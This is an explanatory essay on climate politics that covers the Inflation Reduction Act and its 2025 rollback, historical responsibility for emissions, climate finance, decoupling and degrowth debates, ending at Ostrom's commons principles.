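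The coalition had more success with Joe Biden. In 2020, Ocasio-Cortez co-chaired a task force on his climate policy, and a founder of Sunrise served on it. Biden promised carbon-free electricity by 2035 and said 40 percent of the benefits of climate spending should go to disadvantaged communities.

But the Senate was evenly split, so Biden needed the vote of Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia with money in a coal business. Manchin rejected a plan to pay electricity companies that added clean power quickly and fine those that didn't. He eventually accepted the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which left out the job guarantee and offered about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits. Modelers estimated that the law would bring emissions to about 40 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, compared with about 30 percent without it.

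The law gave each part of the coalition something. The owner of a large solar farm could claim a tax credit worth 30 percent of its cost by paying the usual local wages and training apprentices, but only 6 percent otherwise. Factories and coal regions got extra money. Public power companies, which pay no income tax, could take the credits as cash. Manchin won a rule that the government must offer land for oil and gas drilling before it leases areas for wind and solar power. The Climate Justice Alliance said the law's harms outweighed its benefits, but most large unions and environmental groups supported it. No Republican in Congress voted for it.

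### Why Republican districts did not save the law

By most counts, at least three quarters of the private investment announced under the law was going to Republican districts. If owners and workers defend the value of what they have, this should have helped protect the law. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to keep the energy credits. Two months later, the House voted 215 to 214 for a bill that cut them sharply. A no vote from any one of the 21 would have defeated the bill, but none voted against it.

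The final law, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, ended the credit for electric cars that September. To qualify for credits, wind and solar developers had to start construction within a year or finish by the end of 2027. But Congress kept credits for batteries, nuclear power, carbon capture and biofuels.

The bill that ended the energy credits also extended trillions of dollars in tax cuts, and ending the credits helped pay for them. A Republican who wanted to protect a battery factory would have had to vote against those tax cuts and against Trump, who could support a rival in the next primary. In a safe Republican district, a primary challenge was a bigger threat than losing some votes over a factory.

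Voters also gave politicians little reason to worry. In a Washington Post–University of Maryland poll a year after the law passed, 71 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it. Many of the factories were unfinished, so the people who would have worked there had no jobs to defend yet.

The survival of the credits for carbon capture and biofuels suggests that influence within the Republican Party mattered more than location. Oil companies use carbon capture and farmers grow crops for biofuels, and both groups had close ties to Republicans long before 2022. This fits the theory of distributive conflict, but it makes subsidies a slower remedy than their supporters hoped, because new owners need time to become powerful and an election may come before they do.

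### Does radical protest help moderate groups?

In experiments, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests, such as blocking roads, reduce support for the movement behind them. But such protests may increase support for the movement's more moderate groups. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg told Americans about a moderate group in a movement and varied the description of a second, more radical group. People supported the moderates more when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates then seemed more reasonable. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

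Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's ring road for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and the increase was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. The change is small, and the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests.

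More support for a moderate group also does not necessarily mean lower emissions. *A systematic review of the outcomes of sustained environmental collective action* covers 113 studies of environmental campaigns. Of these, 37 reported complete success, 44 mixed results, and 18 mostly failure, but the studies varied in how much evidence they gave that the campaign caused the result.

### Did the left make climate partisan?

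Critics say that books like Klein's and plans like the Green New Deal taught American conservatives to see climate policy as socialism. The Green New Deal did become partisan quickly. In a survey by Abel Gustafson and colleagues, 64 percent of Republican voters supported it in December 2018, when few had heard of it and the description named no politicians. By April 2019, 44 percent did. Opposition was highest among Republicans who had heard a lot about the plan, and frequent Fox News viewers had heard the most. Most Republicans had supported the plan as described in December, so its contents alone can't explain the drop.

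The larger partisan split over climate change came earlier. In 1997, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Klein published her book in 2014, so neither it nor the Green New Deal could have caused that split.

Republicans also turned against market-based climate policies. John McCain, their presidential candidate in 2008, supported tradable emissions permits. Only eight House Republicans voted for such a scheme in 2009, and the Senate never passed it. Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch, asked politicians to sign a pledge against climate taxes. Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman who had proposed a carbon tax with matching tax cuts, lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin. Together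 with the Global Climate Coalition's earlier campaigns, this is good evidence that industry and party strategy did more to divide Americans than anti-capitalist arguments did.

Environmentalists may still have made the partisan division worse. Jeffrey Heninger studied how their cause became partisan so that advocates of AI safety could keep the same thing from happening to theirs. He focused on the environmental movement's decisions because other activists face similar ones, though he considered the choices of fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more blameworthy. His study can therefore help activists identify mistakes to avoid, but it is less useful for judging how much those mistakes mattered compared with the industry's lobbying.

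Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found some support for this concern in decades of American news coverage. Messages about climate from Democratic politicians were more common than those from Republican politicians or organised sceptics, and Republican voters seem to have become more sceptical in reaction to the Democrats' messages. This suggests that a close association with one party can damage a cause even when the party's proposals are moderate, like the carbon prices and green investment favoured by Al Gore, the best-known of these Democrats.

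Britain had anti-capitalist climate protesters too, but its Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008. That agreement lasted until the Conservative leadership turned against the country's climate targets, and in 2025 the party promised to repeal the act.

### What anti-capitalists and reformers won

Most of these campaigns asked for reforms that would leave capitalism in place. A company still has private owners after it pays damages or after a university sells its shares in the company. Many of the people who occupied forests and offices were anti-capitalists, but reformers decided what went into the Inflation Reduction Act, and they chose to make clean energy more profitable for private companies.

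The clearest anti-capitalist victory in the United States is probably New York's Build Public Renewables Act of 2023, which the Democratic Socialists of America spent four years campaigning for. The act allows the state's public power authority to build and own wind and solar farms, including ones that private developers might not find profitable enough. So far the authority plans to build only a few gigawatts, and it was counting on federal tax credits that Congress cut in 2025.

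## Who should pay, rich countries or all countries?

Most campaigners in rich countries fought over who should pay within their own country, while governments at UN climate conferences fight over which countries should pay. Poorer countries want the countries that emitted most of the carbon dioxide now in the air to cut their emissions first and to cover some of other countries' costs.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

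Governments agreed in Article 3 of the 1992 *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under this principle, all countries must act, but rich ones must do more and act sooner.

The 1992 UN climate convention asks countries to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities." This wording gives two reasons for asking more of rich countries. "Responsibilities" suggests that they caused more of the problem, and "capabilities" that they can better afford to fix it. These reasons can apply to different countries. Ukraine is poor but has emitted a lot, much more than Qatar, which is rich. At the Rio summit in 1992, the United States said for the record that rich countries should lead because of their wealth and expertise,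 and that it accepted no liability.

The convention has two lists of countries. Annex I contains the rich countries and the former communist countries of Europe, whose goal was to return their emissions to the 1990 level. Annex II contains only the rich countries, which must also help pay other countries' costs. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits only for Annex I countries, as the senators behind the Byrd–Hagel resolution had feared.

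Governments have barely changed the lists since. South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are on neither list, though their people are now richer on average than people in Greece, which has to pay. Turkey was on both lists until 2001, when it persuaded other governments to take it off Annex II.

In the Paris Agreement, governments kept the principle but added "in the light of different national circumstances", a phrase from a 2014 joint statement by the United States and China. They also stopped using the lists, but let poorer countries take longer to adopt a limit on all their emissions. Rich countries must still provide money, while others may do so voluntarily. At American insistence, governments added that the agreement's article on climate damage gives no basis for liability or compensation.

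### How the answer changes with the measure

The table shows how much a country's share of the blame depends on what one counts. Most of the figures come from Hickel (2020), *Quantifying national responsibility for climate breakdown*. The per-person figures are his totals divided by population. All the figures stop at 2015, when the EU still included Britain, and leave out emissions from clearing land.

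| Measure | United States | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world carbon dioxide in 2015 | 15% | 10% | 29% | 7% |
| Tonnes per person in 2015 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Share since 1850, by where people emitted it | 26% | 23% | 12% | 3% |
| Share since 1850, by consumption from 1970 | 28% | 25% | 11% | 3% |
| Share of emissions above an equal share | 40% | 29% | 0% | 0% |

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so countries' total emissions since 1850 are a better guide to who caused the warming than their current emissions, which are more useful for working out where future cuts have to come from.

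To count emissions by consumption, researchers subtract the emissions from making a country's exports and add those from making its imports, as Our World in Data's *Per capita consumption-based CO₂ emissions* (2026) explains. The emissions from making a washing machine in China for sale in Germany then count as Germany's. Counting this way lowers China's share of historical emissions by only one percentage point.

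Counting emissions from land clearing and from gases other than carbon dioxide changes these shares more. Annex I countries then account for about half of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850, and the countries required to pay account for less than 40 percent.

Dividing total emissions since 1850 by today's population again makes the United States look worst. In a Carbon Brief analysis, republished by Eco-Business as *World's biggest historic polluter*, the American figure is more than twice the EU's, about 7 times China's and 25 times India's.

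### Hickel's equal shares

The anthropologist Jason Hickel starts from the premise that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere. He takes 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide as the safe limit, which he says the air passed in 1990. Since 1850, people had by then emitted 830 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and industry. He treats that amount as the world's safe budget and divides it among countries:

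*fair share = 830 × (country's average population ÷ world's average population)*

The United States had an average of 5 percent of the world's people from 1850 to 2015, so its fair share is 41.5 billion tonnes. It emitted 420.4 billion, an excess of 378.9 billion. That is 40 percent of all countries' combined excess of 949.6 billion tonnes. India emitted 43.2 billion tonnes of its fair share of 133.4 billion, and China emitted 159.6 billion of its 189 billion.

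The United States produced 28 percent of all emissions; the 40 percent is its share of only those emissions that exceeded countries' equal shares. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether or not the country that emits it has used up its share, so Hickel is making a moral judgement that a country owes nothing for emissions within its share. Someone who rejects equal shares, perhaps because people in cold countries need more heating, has no reason to accept the 40 percent.

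Hickel expected China to exceed its share soon. China had 29.4 billion tonnes left in 2015 and was emitting about 9 billion a year, so it probably passed its share around 2019. At that rate, its excess would have reached about 60 billion tonnes by the end of 2025, close to Britain's excess of 66 billion in 2015.

The result also depends on the starting date. Hickel cites a study by Damon Matthews, who compared each country's emissions per person with the world average. Counting only from 1990, Matthews put the American share of the total debt at 32 percent. Russia and Brazil came next with about 10 percent each, and India still had the largest credit.

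One argument for a later date is that people before about 1990 didn't know how much harm their emissions were doing. Hickel answers that a country caused its emissions whether it knew or not, though he accepts that ignorance may reduce what it owes. He adds that industrialising countries knew they were doing other kinds of harm, such as taking land and trading slaves. This second reply is weak, because knowing about one harm doesn't make someone liable for another that nobody had foreseen.

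Critics of rich countries have better replies to the excuse of ignorance. Hickel's figures show that 45 percent of the emissions up to 2015 came after 1990, and the share has since passed half, so ignorance excuses at most the emissions before 1990. People can also owe something without being at fault. Someone who unknowingly inherits a stolen painting has to give it back, and today's Americans and Europeans inherited roads, factories and universities that cheap coal and oil helped pay for.

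A country's fair share also depends on the population figures used. Nigeria had an average of 1.6 percent of the world's people over Hickel's period but has almost 3 percent now, so using today's population would raise its fair share by more than half. But it would also reward countries for rapid population growth. Most Americans alive today were born after much of the carbon dioxide was emitted, and some moved there from countries that Hickel counts as creditors. He avoids the question of what these people owe by treating nations, rather than individuals, as debtors.

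Changes of government also make it harder to decide who should pay. Hickel leaves open whether Britain is responsible for India's emissions under British rule, which ended in 1947. In 2023, Carbon Brief assigned colonies' emissions to the countries that ruled them, which nearly doubled Britain's historical total.

### A bargain or a debt?

People who see climate change mainly as a collective action problem tend to treat the dispute over who is responsible for past emissions as an obstacle to a deal, and they think payments can remove it. Suppose it costs $20 to cut a tonne of emissions in India and $80 in Germany. If Germany pays India $40 to make the cut, Germany saves $40 and India gains $20, and they don't have to settle the dispute first. The ozone treaty's fund worked roughly this way.

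The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach defended this approach in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). They argued that a climate treaty must leave every state better off by its own standards, and that adding claims about past wrongs would make agreement less likely. But applied strictly, this logic can require victims to pay polluters. If Bangladesh has more to lose from warming than the United States does, it has more reason to offer money for emissions cuts.

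Hickel calls rich countries' excess emissions "atmospheric colonisation". He argues that these countries took more than their share of the atmosphere, just as many of them had taken labour and raw materials from poorer countries. On this view, rich countries owe poorer countries a debt, which they have to pay whether or not they get anything in return.

The comparison with colonialism describes the effect better than the cause. Germany had a far smaller and shorter-lived empire than Britain, but its excess (72.9 billion tonnes) is larger. Ukraine, which Moscow ruled for most of the period, has an excess of 20.6 billion tonnes, much of it from Soviet industry. Excess emissions seem to follow coal and heavy industry more closely than empire, although Britain's first coal-powered mills spun cotton that slaves had grown.

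The two views also differ on which countries to pay. A bargainer would pay countries that emit a lot and can cut cheaply, such as Indonesia, while a debtor would pay those that suffer most, including Nepal, which has hardly any emissions to cut. By this test, rich countries have behaved more like bargainers. In 2022, about 60 percent of the climate finance they reported was for cutting emissions, and less than 30 percent was for *adaptation*, or preparing for floods, heat and other effects of climate change.

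### The 300 billion dollar goal

In 2009 rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020, but they did not reach that level until 2022. At the 2024 conference in Baku, governments agreed on a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources. India's delegate called the deal an "optical illusion".

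*Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026) reports that rich countries raised a record $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024. This includes private investment that public money attracted, and most of the public money consists of loans. Loans can make sense as part of a bargain, because a solar farm earns money to repay them, but rich countries can't settle any debt they owe poorer countries by lending them money.

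The next few years look worse. Governments have pledged only $11.7 billion a year in public climate finance for the rest of the decade, down from about $40 billion, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). Nearly all the earlier pledges expired in 2025, and Britain is the only major donor to have made a new one. Germany, France and Japan may still announce theirs, so the drop reflects pledges not yet made and doesn't show that spending has already fallen.

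Free-riding helps explain the shortfall. The $300 billion goal is collective, with no national quotas, so each donor can hope that others will pay. Rich countries could set quotas using Hickel's shares of excess emissions, in which case the United States would owe $120 billion a year, and the EU and Britain together $87 billion. The US government reported a record of about $11 billion in 2024, but Gabbatiss now expects it to contribute nothing.

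### The loss and damage fund

*Loss and damage* is the harm from climate change that people fail to prevent or adapt to. Small island states first asked for compensation for it in 1991. Rich countries resisted for three decades before agreeing to a fund in 2022. The fund is the closest climate finance has come to repaying a debt, because the money doesn't pay for emissions cuts. But donors give voluntarily and don't admit liability.

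On 26 August 2026, a mountainside collapsed in the Himalayas and caused a flood that killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal and China. Scientists found that warming had thinned the glaciers and thawed the frozen ground that held the rock together. In October, the UN climate fund's board provisionally set aside $20 million for Nepal, its first award. ABC News' *UN climate fund promises just $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (2026) puts the cost of recovery at $4.7 billion, so the award would cover about 0.4 percent of it.

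Countries have pledged a little over $820 million to the fund, and poorer countries have sent it 176 requests worth about $2.8 billion. The United Arab Emirates, which has no duty to pay, pledged $100 million in 2023, as much as Germany. The United States pledged $17.5 million and left the fund's board in 2025.

At the Antalya conference, the poorest countries wanted the text to call on rich countries to provide new grants. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the final version dropped even a mention of "adequate and predictable resources". Hong writes for a group that campaigns for developing countries. The Arab Group wanted the text to cite an earlier decision that urges rich countries to contribute and makes contributions from developing countries voluntary. The group's members include some of the world's richest oil exporters,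 which the convention still treats as developing countries.

### The court's opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an opinion on climate change after Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, led a campaign for one. The judges held unanimously that countries have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A country that breaches this duty may have to pay compensation if the victim can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage. Approving new oil fields or subsidising fossil fuels could count as a breach.

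Part of this duty comes from general international law, so it also binds countries that leave the climate treaties, as the United States is doing. This gives poorer countries a legal argument, which rich governments had kept out of the Paris Agreement.

It will be hard to use the opinion to obtain payment, because it is advisory, names no country and sets no sum. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general authority to hear cases against it, so Vanuatu can't simply sue them there. The judges also said that a country's status as developed or developing isn't fixed, which rich countries can quote when they ask China to pay.

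### China and India

In 2023, China's total emissions since 1850 passed the EU's, at 312 billion tonnes against 303 billion, according to Carbon Brief figures reported by NewsBase. Both totals include emissions from clearing land, and the EU's leaves out Britain. Adding Britain's roughly 76 billion tonnes from fossil fuels would put the EU back ahead. China is unlikely ever to catch up with the United States, which had emitted 532 billion tonnes.

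China also now emits more per person than the EU, and Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes 32 percent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions to it. It is hard to argue that China has the same claim to help as Nepal. But its average income is still well below that of most rich countries, and its renewable energy and electric vehicles account for half of the emissions that these technologies avoid worldwide.

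China's government insists that China is a developing country and that its contributions are voluntary. In 2024, it said it had provided about $24 billion to other developing countries since 2016, or roughly $3 billion a year. Rich countries want China to pay more, partly because they would otherwise have to fill the gap the United States has left. Carbon Brief reports that governments in Antalya also failed to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

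India may soon matter more to this dispute than China. The Global Carbon Project expects India's emissions to grow by 4.4 percent in 2026, while those of China, the United States and the EU fall. India still gets most of its electricity from coal and will build many more power stations, so someone bargaining for lower emissions would want to pay for clean ones now. India has the largest credit in Hickel's accounts, so someone who thinks rich countries owe a debt would also want to pay India.

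## Must economies stop growing?

India's emissions are rising largely because its economy is growing, and hardly anyone thinks that growth should stop. The dispute over growth is about whether rich countries can cut emissions fast enough while producing more every year.

*Decoupling* means that economic output grows while emissions grow more slowly (relative decoupling) or fall (absolute decoupling). Supporters of *green growth* think that carbon prices, subsidies and better technology can produce enough decoupling. Supporters of *degrowth* disagree. *A call for psychological and behavioural science on degrowth* (Krpan, Basso and colleagues, 2025) defines degrowth as "a democratically planned reduction of unnecessary production and consumption". *Ecomodernists*, like supporters of green growth, want economies to grow, but they put more faith in nuclear power, dense cities and high-yield farms,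 which they think will let people become richer while using less land.

Green growth fits the economists' diagnosis, since a carbon price corrects an externality and leaves the rest of the economy alone. Ecomodernists worry less about free-riding, because no country needs to make a sacrifice if clean energy is the cheapest kind. Degrowth usually goes with the anti-capitalist diagnosis. Hickel, one of its best-known advocates, has also presented its main proposals under a different name, in *How popular is ecosocialist transformation?*

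But many socialists reject degrowth. Huber wants workers to have more cheap electricity, and the socialist writer Leigh Phillips defends nuclear power and industrial farming. Soviet planners pursued growth too. The economist Herman Daly, on the other hand, proposed an economy of constant size that kept markets and private property.

### The arithmetic of growth

The energy economist Yoichi Kaya popularised an identity that splits emissions into four factors:

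*emissions = population × (output ÷ population) × (energy ÷ output) × (carbon ÷ energy)*

Output means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. The equation is true by definition, because the terms on the right cancel until only carbon is left. Supporters of green growth rely on cutting the last two factors, energy per unit of output and carbon per unit of energy. Supporters of degrowth would also let output per person fall in rich countries.

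In 2019, UNEP estimated that world emissions would have to fall 7.6 percent a year during the 2020s to limit warming to 1.5°C. If emissions must fall 7 percent a year while output grows 2 percent, emissions per unit of output must fall about 9 percent a year (0.93 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 0.912). If energy per unit of output falls 2 percent a year, carbon per unit of energy must fall about 7 percent. With no growth, emissions per unit of output would need to fall 7 percent a year, and if output shrank 2 percent a year, about 5 percent.

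The world is far from any of these rates. Energy-related emissions rose about 0.4 percent in 2025 while world output rose about 3.1 percent, according to GreenTech Lead's *Global CO2 Emissions Reach 38.4 bn Tonnes in 2025 as Growth Slows*. Emissions per unit of output therefore fell about 2.6 percent. If they had fallen just as much with no growth in output, total emissions would have fallen 2.6 percent instead of rising, still far short of 7 percent.

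We can't use the identity to predict what would happen if growth stopped, because its factors affect one another. A growing economy may replace its old power stations sooner, but an economy that needs less energy has fewer to replace.

### How common is decoupling?

*A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) covered 835 studies and found that relative decoupling was common and absolute decoupling rare. The best evidence of absolute decoupling came from 18 countries whose emissions fell by a median of 2.4 percent a year between 2005 and 2015, even counting the emissions from making their imports. Nearly half of the fall came from a smaller share of fossil fuels in energy use, and over a third from lower energy use. Slow economic growth of 1 to 2 percent a year also helped.

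They found much less decoupling for materials. Rich countries often seemed to be using less because they imported more finished goods, which left the mining to other countries. Output was also closely tied to the energy that does useful work, such as turning a wheel. Economies could still get the same useful work from less energy, because a petrol engine wastes most of the energy in its fuel and an electric motor wastes very little.

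Haberl and colleagues concluded that decoupling at the observed rates could not deliver large, rapid cuts. But they said that its past rarity didn't prove it would stay rare, and newer counts suggest that it has become more common.

| Source | Period | What counts as absolute decoupling | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogel and Hickel | 2013–2019 | Output grew every year and emissions, including those from imports, fell steadily | 11 of 36 rich countries |
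| ECIU | 2015–2023 | Output was higher and emissions lower at the end than at the start | 43 of 113 |
| CSIRO | 2016–2025 | Emissions fell significantly while the economy grew | 40 |

The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British think tank that supports climate action, found only 32 such countries in the decade before the Paris Agreement. ECIU's *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025) reports that the 43 countries produce 46 percent of the world's output and 36 percent of its emissions. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports a similar increase, from 22 countries in 2006–2015 to 40.

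ECIU's headline figure, from Frances Green's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*, is less impressive than it looks because it combines absolute and relative decoupling. About half of the 92 percent is relative, including China and India, whose emissions rose over the period. But Green also reports that absolute decoupling is widespread in rich countries after adjusting for imports, so moving factories abroad can't explain most of their decoupling.

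Some cases are doubtful. In *A response to Jonathan Aldred* (2026), the economist Timothée Parrique, who supports degrowth, disputes two celebrated ones, Romania and Ireland. Ireland's output jumped by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinationals moved patents and other assets there for tax reasons. Its emissions per unit of output therefore show very little about how the Irish live.

### How fast would be fast enough?

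Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, accept that absolute decoupling happens but argue that it is much too slow. They took the carbon dioxide the world could still emit from 2020 with an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, and divided it among countries by population. The 11 countries in the table had been cutting emissions by an average of 1.6 percent a year. To stay within their shares, they would have needed to cut them by 30 percent a year by 2025. At their actual pace, they would take more than 220 years to cut emissions by 95 percent. Even for a limit of 1.7°C, their emissions per unit of output would have needed to fall almost four times as fast.

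The study is better evidence that rich countries are cutting emissions too slowly than that growth is the reason. Britain came closest to its required pace, which was to reach cuts of 16 percent a year by 2025. Its emissions fell 3.1 percent a year, while its emissions per unit of output fell 5.3 percent. If its economy had stopped growing and nothing else had changed, its emissions would have fallen 5.3 percent a year, which would have closed only about a sixth of the gap.

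Vogel and Hickel would reply that they don't propose shrinking everything equally. Cutting flights and beef while expanding health care also lowers emissions per unit of output, so emissions could fall much faster than output. They cite a scenario in which 30 European countries reduce their energy use by 55 percent by 2050, with about half of that reduction coming from consuming less.

Even so, they concede that the most ambitious national plans of this kind fall slightly short of the 1.5°C shares, and that countries such as Belgium and the United States might overshoot theirs whatever they do. The target has since become harder to meet. According to CSIRO, the world's remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C is now less than four years of current emissions. Because almost no policy can meet this target, it isn't a good test for choosing between growth and degrowth.

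### The degrowth programme

*Degrowth can work* (Hickel, Kallis and colleagues, 2022) proposes that rich countries abandon GDP growth as a goal. Governments would scale down production of goods that do a lot of damage and meet few needs, such as private jets, SUVs, fast fashion and industrial beef. They would tax wealth, perhaps cap incomes, and require manufacturers to make durable goods that owners can repair. Everyone would have access to affordable housing, good public services and a guaranteed public job.

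Degrowth differs from a recession, although critics often describe it as a deliberate one. *Defining degrowth* (Parrique, 2025) calls such descriptions misunderstandings. In a recession, companies cut whatever has become unprofitable and people lose their jobs, whereas under degrowth, governments would choose what to cut and share out the remaining work.

Sharing out the available work would mean shorter hours for each person. If each hour of work produces 1.5 percent more every year but total output stays the same, the economy needs about 1.5 percent fewer hours each year. After ten years, a 40-hour week would have to shrink to about 34.5 hours to keep everyone employed. If output fell, hours would have to fall faster. Many people would enjoy the free time, but governments would have to pay for pensions and care for an ageing population without economic growth. Haberl and colleagues suggest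 that governments avoid such policies partly because they rely on growth for tax revenue, jobs and public support.

Degrowth also faces the obstacles that weaken other climate policies. Airlines and carmakers would fight it as hard as coal companies fight a carbon tax. If one country consumed less, others could free-ride on its cuts, and lower oil prices would encourage them to burn more. Degrowth in rich countries would also have a limited direct effect on world emissions, because the United States, the European Union and Japan together release only about a fifth of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. Advocates answer that rich countries should leave the remaining carbon budget to poorer ones. This argument is about fairness, so it still holds if the effect on emissions is small.

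### Is the research any good?

In *Reviewing studies of degrowth*, Savin and van den Bergh (2024) looked at 561 academic publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title. Only 17 contained an original mathematical model and 54 analysed data, so they classed almost 90 percent as opinion. Many of the data studies were very small. One described an American ecovillage with about 30 residents, and another compared two Greek islands, one of which has around 200 people.

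They also found that the titles, abstracts and keywords rarely mentioned climate policy or political feasibility. They think degrowth advocates are mistaken about why climate policy has failed. Advocates say the usual policies don't work, but governments have rarely tried strict versions because too few people support them. A more radical programme would probably have even less support.

*A response to Savin and van den Bergh* (Parrique, 2024) objects that the sample left out much of the best research. Julia Steinberger led a project that produced 33 papers, about half of them using data or models, but only two would have qualified for the sample. One study of a degrowth scenario uses the word "degrowth" 32 times in seven pages, but not in its title. Parrique also calls Savin and van den Bergh inconsistent for describing Naomi Klein as promoting degrowth, since *This Changes Everything* mentions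 the word only three times. Parrique adds that theory isn't the same as opinion, and that Keynes's *General Theory* would count as opinion by their standard.

He is right about the sample and about theory, so the 90 percent figure is weak evidence of the field's quality. His defence is weaker on feasibility. He correctly points out that proposals such as a basic income and housing cooperatives have aims besides cutting emissions, but they still need votes to pass.

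Van den Bergh offers a rival proposal, *agrowth*, in which governments would adopt strict environmental policies and ignore what happens to GDP. In practice, this may not differ much from what Vogel and Hickel want, since they also reject lowering GDP as a way to cut emissions. But taxing carbon heavily and letting people decide what to give up is quite different from having the government decide for them.

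### The ecomodernists

In 2015, eighteen scholars and campaigners, including Stewart Brand and Ted Nordhaus (a nephew of the economist), published *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*. They hoped for "a good, or even great, Anthropocene". Their argument is mainly about land. Growing 100 tonnes of wheat takes 25 hectares at a yield of 4 tonnes per hectare but only 12.5 at 8 tonnes, so doubling the yield frees half the land for forest. They also preferred nuclear power because it produces a lot of energy in a small space, and they doubted that most renewables could supply a modern economy.

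France is their best example. It built dozens of reactors after the 1973 oil crisis, and between 1980 and 1990 its emissions fell by about a fifth while its economy grew by about a quarter. Emissions per unit of output therefore fell by more than 4 percent a year, roughly half the rate in the worked example above.

But France hasn't been able to repeat this. It began building a reactor at Flamanville in 2007 and connected it to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the planned cost. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell to about 9 percent in 2024, while solar's rose from about 1 percent in 2015 to about 7 percent. The authors were probably right that cheap clean energy would do more than appeals for restraint, but they backed nuclear power, which was the wrong kind.

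The evidence on farming supports them better. World cereal harvests have more than tripled since 1961 on only slightly more land. Ben Phalan and colleagues (2011) found in Ghana and India that most bird and tree species would do better if farmers produced the same food on less land and left the rest wild. Sri Lanka's government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser in 2021, partly to save foreign currency, and reversed most of the ban within months as harvests fell. Critics reply that fertiliser pollutes rivers and releases nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. Higher yields also make farming more profitable, which can lead farmers to clear more forest unless a government protects it.

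The French philosopher Bruno Latour complained that the authors wrote as if they had no enemies. The omission is serious because coal mine owners will resist clean energy however cheap it is.

### What governments and voters chose

Governments have overwhelmingly chosen green growth. South Korea made it a national strategy in 2009, though its emissions kept rising until 2018. The European Commission introduced its Green Deal in 2019 as a "new growth strategy". Ecomodernist ideas have also gained influence, and in 2023 more than 20 countries pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050.

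No national government has adopted degrowth. Supporters have held two conferences in the European Parliament, according to World Commerce Review's *Assessing degrowth*, and a few governments have borrowed parts of the programme without calling them degrowth. When Russian gas supplies collapsed in 2022, France adopted a plan, which it called "sobriety", to cut energy use by 10 percent in two years.

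Degrowth's proposals are much more popular than its name. In a survey of 1,250 Canadians that Savin and van den Bergh describe, people reacted well to "green economy", neutrally to "postgrowth" and worst to "sustainable degrowth". LSE's *First comprehensive investigation shows large support for core ideas of ‘degrowth’* (2025) reports that 74 to 84 percent of people in Britain and 67 to 73 percent in the United States supported the proposals. Krpan, Basso and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing public support for degrowth*, found substantial support for the full proposal whether or not they called it degrowth.

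Hickel and Kallis helped write that study, and the proposal included popular benefits such as a job guarantee. Respondents also hadn't heard months of attacks on it from opponents, as American voters had with the Green New Deal.

Switzerland offers a harder test, because its citizens vote on individual policies after hearing from both sides.

| Proposal | Vote | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Higher charges on fuel and a new one on flights | June 2021 | 48% |
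| Net-zero emissions by 2050, with subsidies for clean heating | June 2023 | 59% |
| Bring the economy within the planet's limits in ten years | February 2025 | 30% |
| A 50 percent tax on very large inheritances to pay for climate policy | November 2025 | 22% |

The proposal to respect the planet's limits came from the youth wing of the Greens and was the closest of the four to degrowth. Swiss voters reject most proposals that campaigners put on the ballot, so the last two results partly reflect general caution. But voters also rejected the fuel and flight charges, which came from parliament. The net-zero law, the only one of the four to pass, offered people money to replace their oil and gas heaters and contained no new taxes or bans.

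## Can many overlapping institutions protect the climate without a world authority?

Villagers in Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, have shared their summer pastures under written rules since 1483. A 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. Each family's hay therefore limited its herd, and the villagers avoided the ruin that Hardin predicted.

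Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying arrangements like this one. In 2009 she argued that climate policymakers could learn from them and rely on *polycentric governance*, in which many independent, overlapping bodies make rules at several levels and no single body is in charge.

### How farmers share a river

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. She also described fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, who take turns at the best fishing spots. The rules differed, but she found that all the long-lived systems shared seven features and that the larger ones also had an eighth. The table shows how these features work on the canals around Valencia, in Spain, where 84 farmers met in a monastery in 1435 to approve rules for sharing water.

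| Principle | Valencia's canals |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Certain plots have a right to water, and other land gets only the surplus or none |
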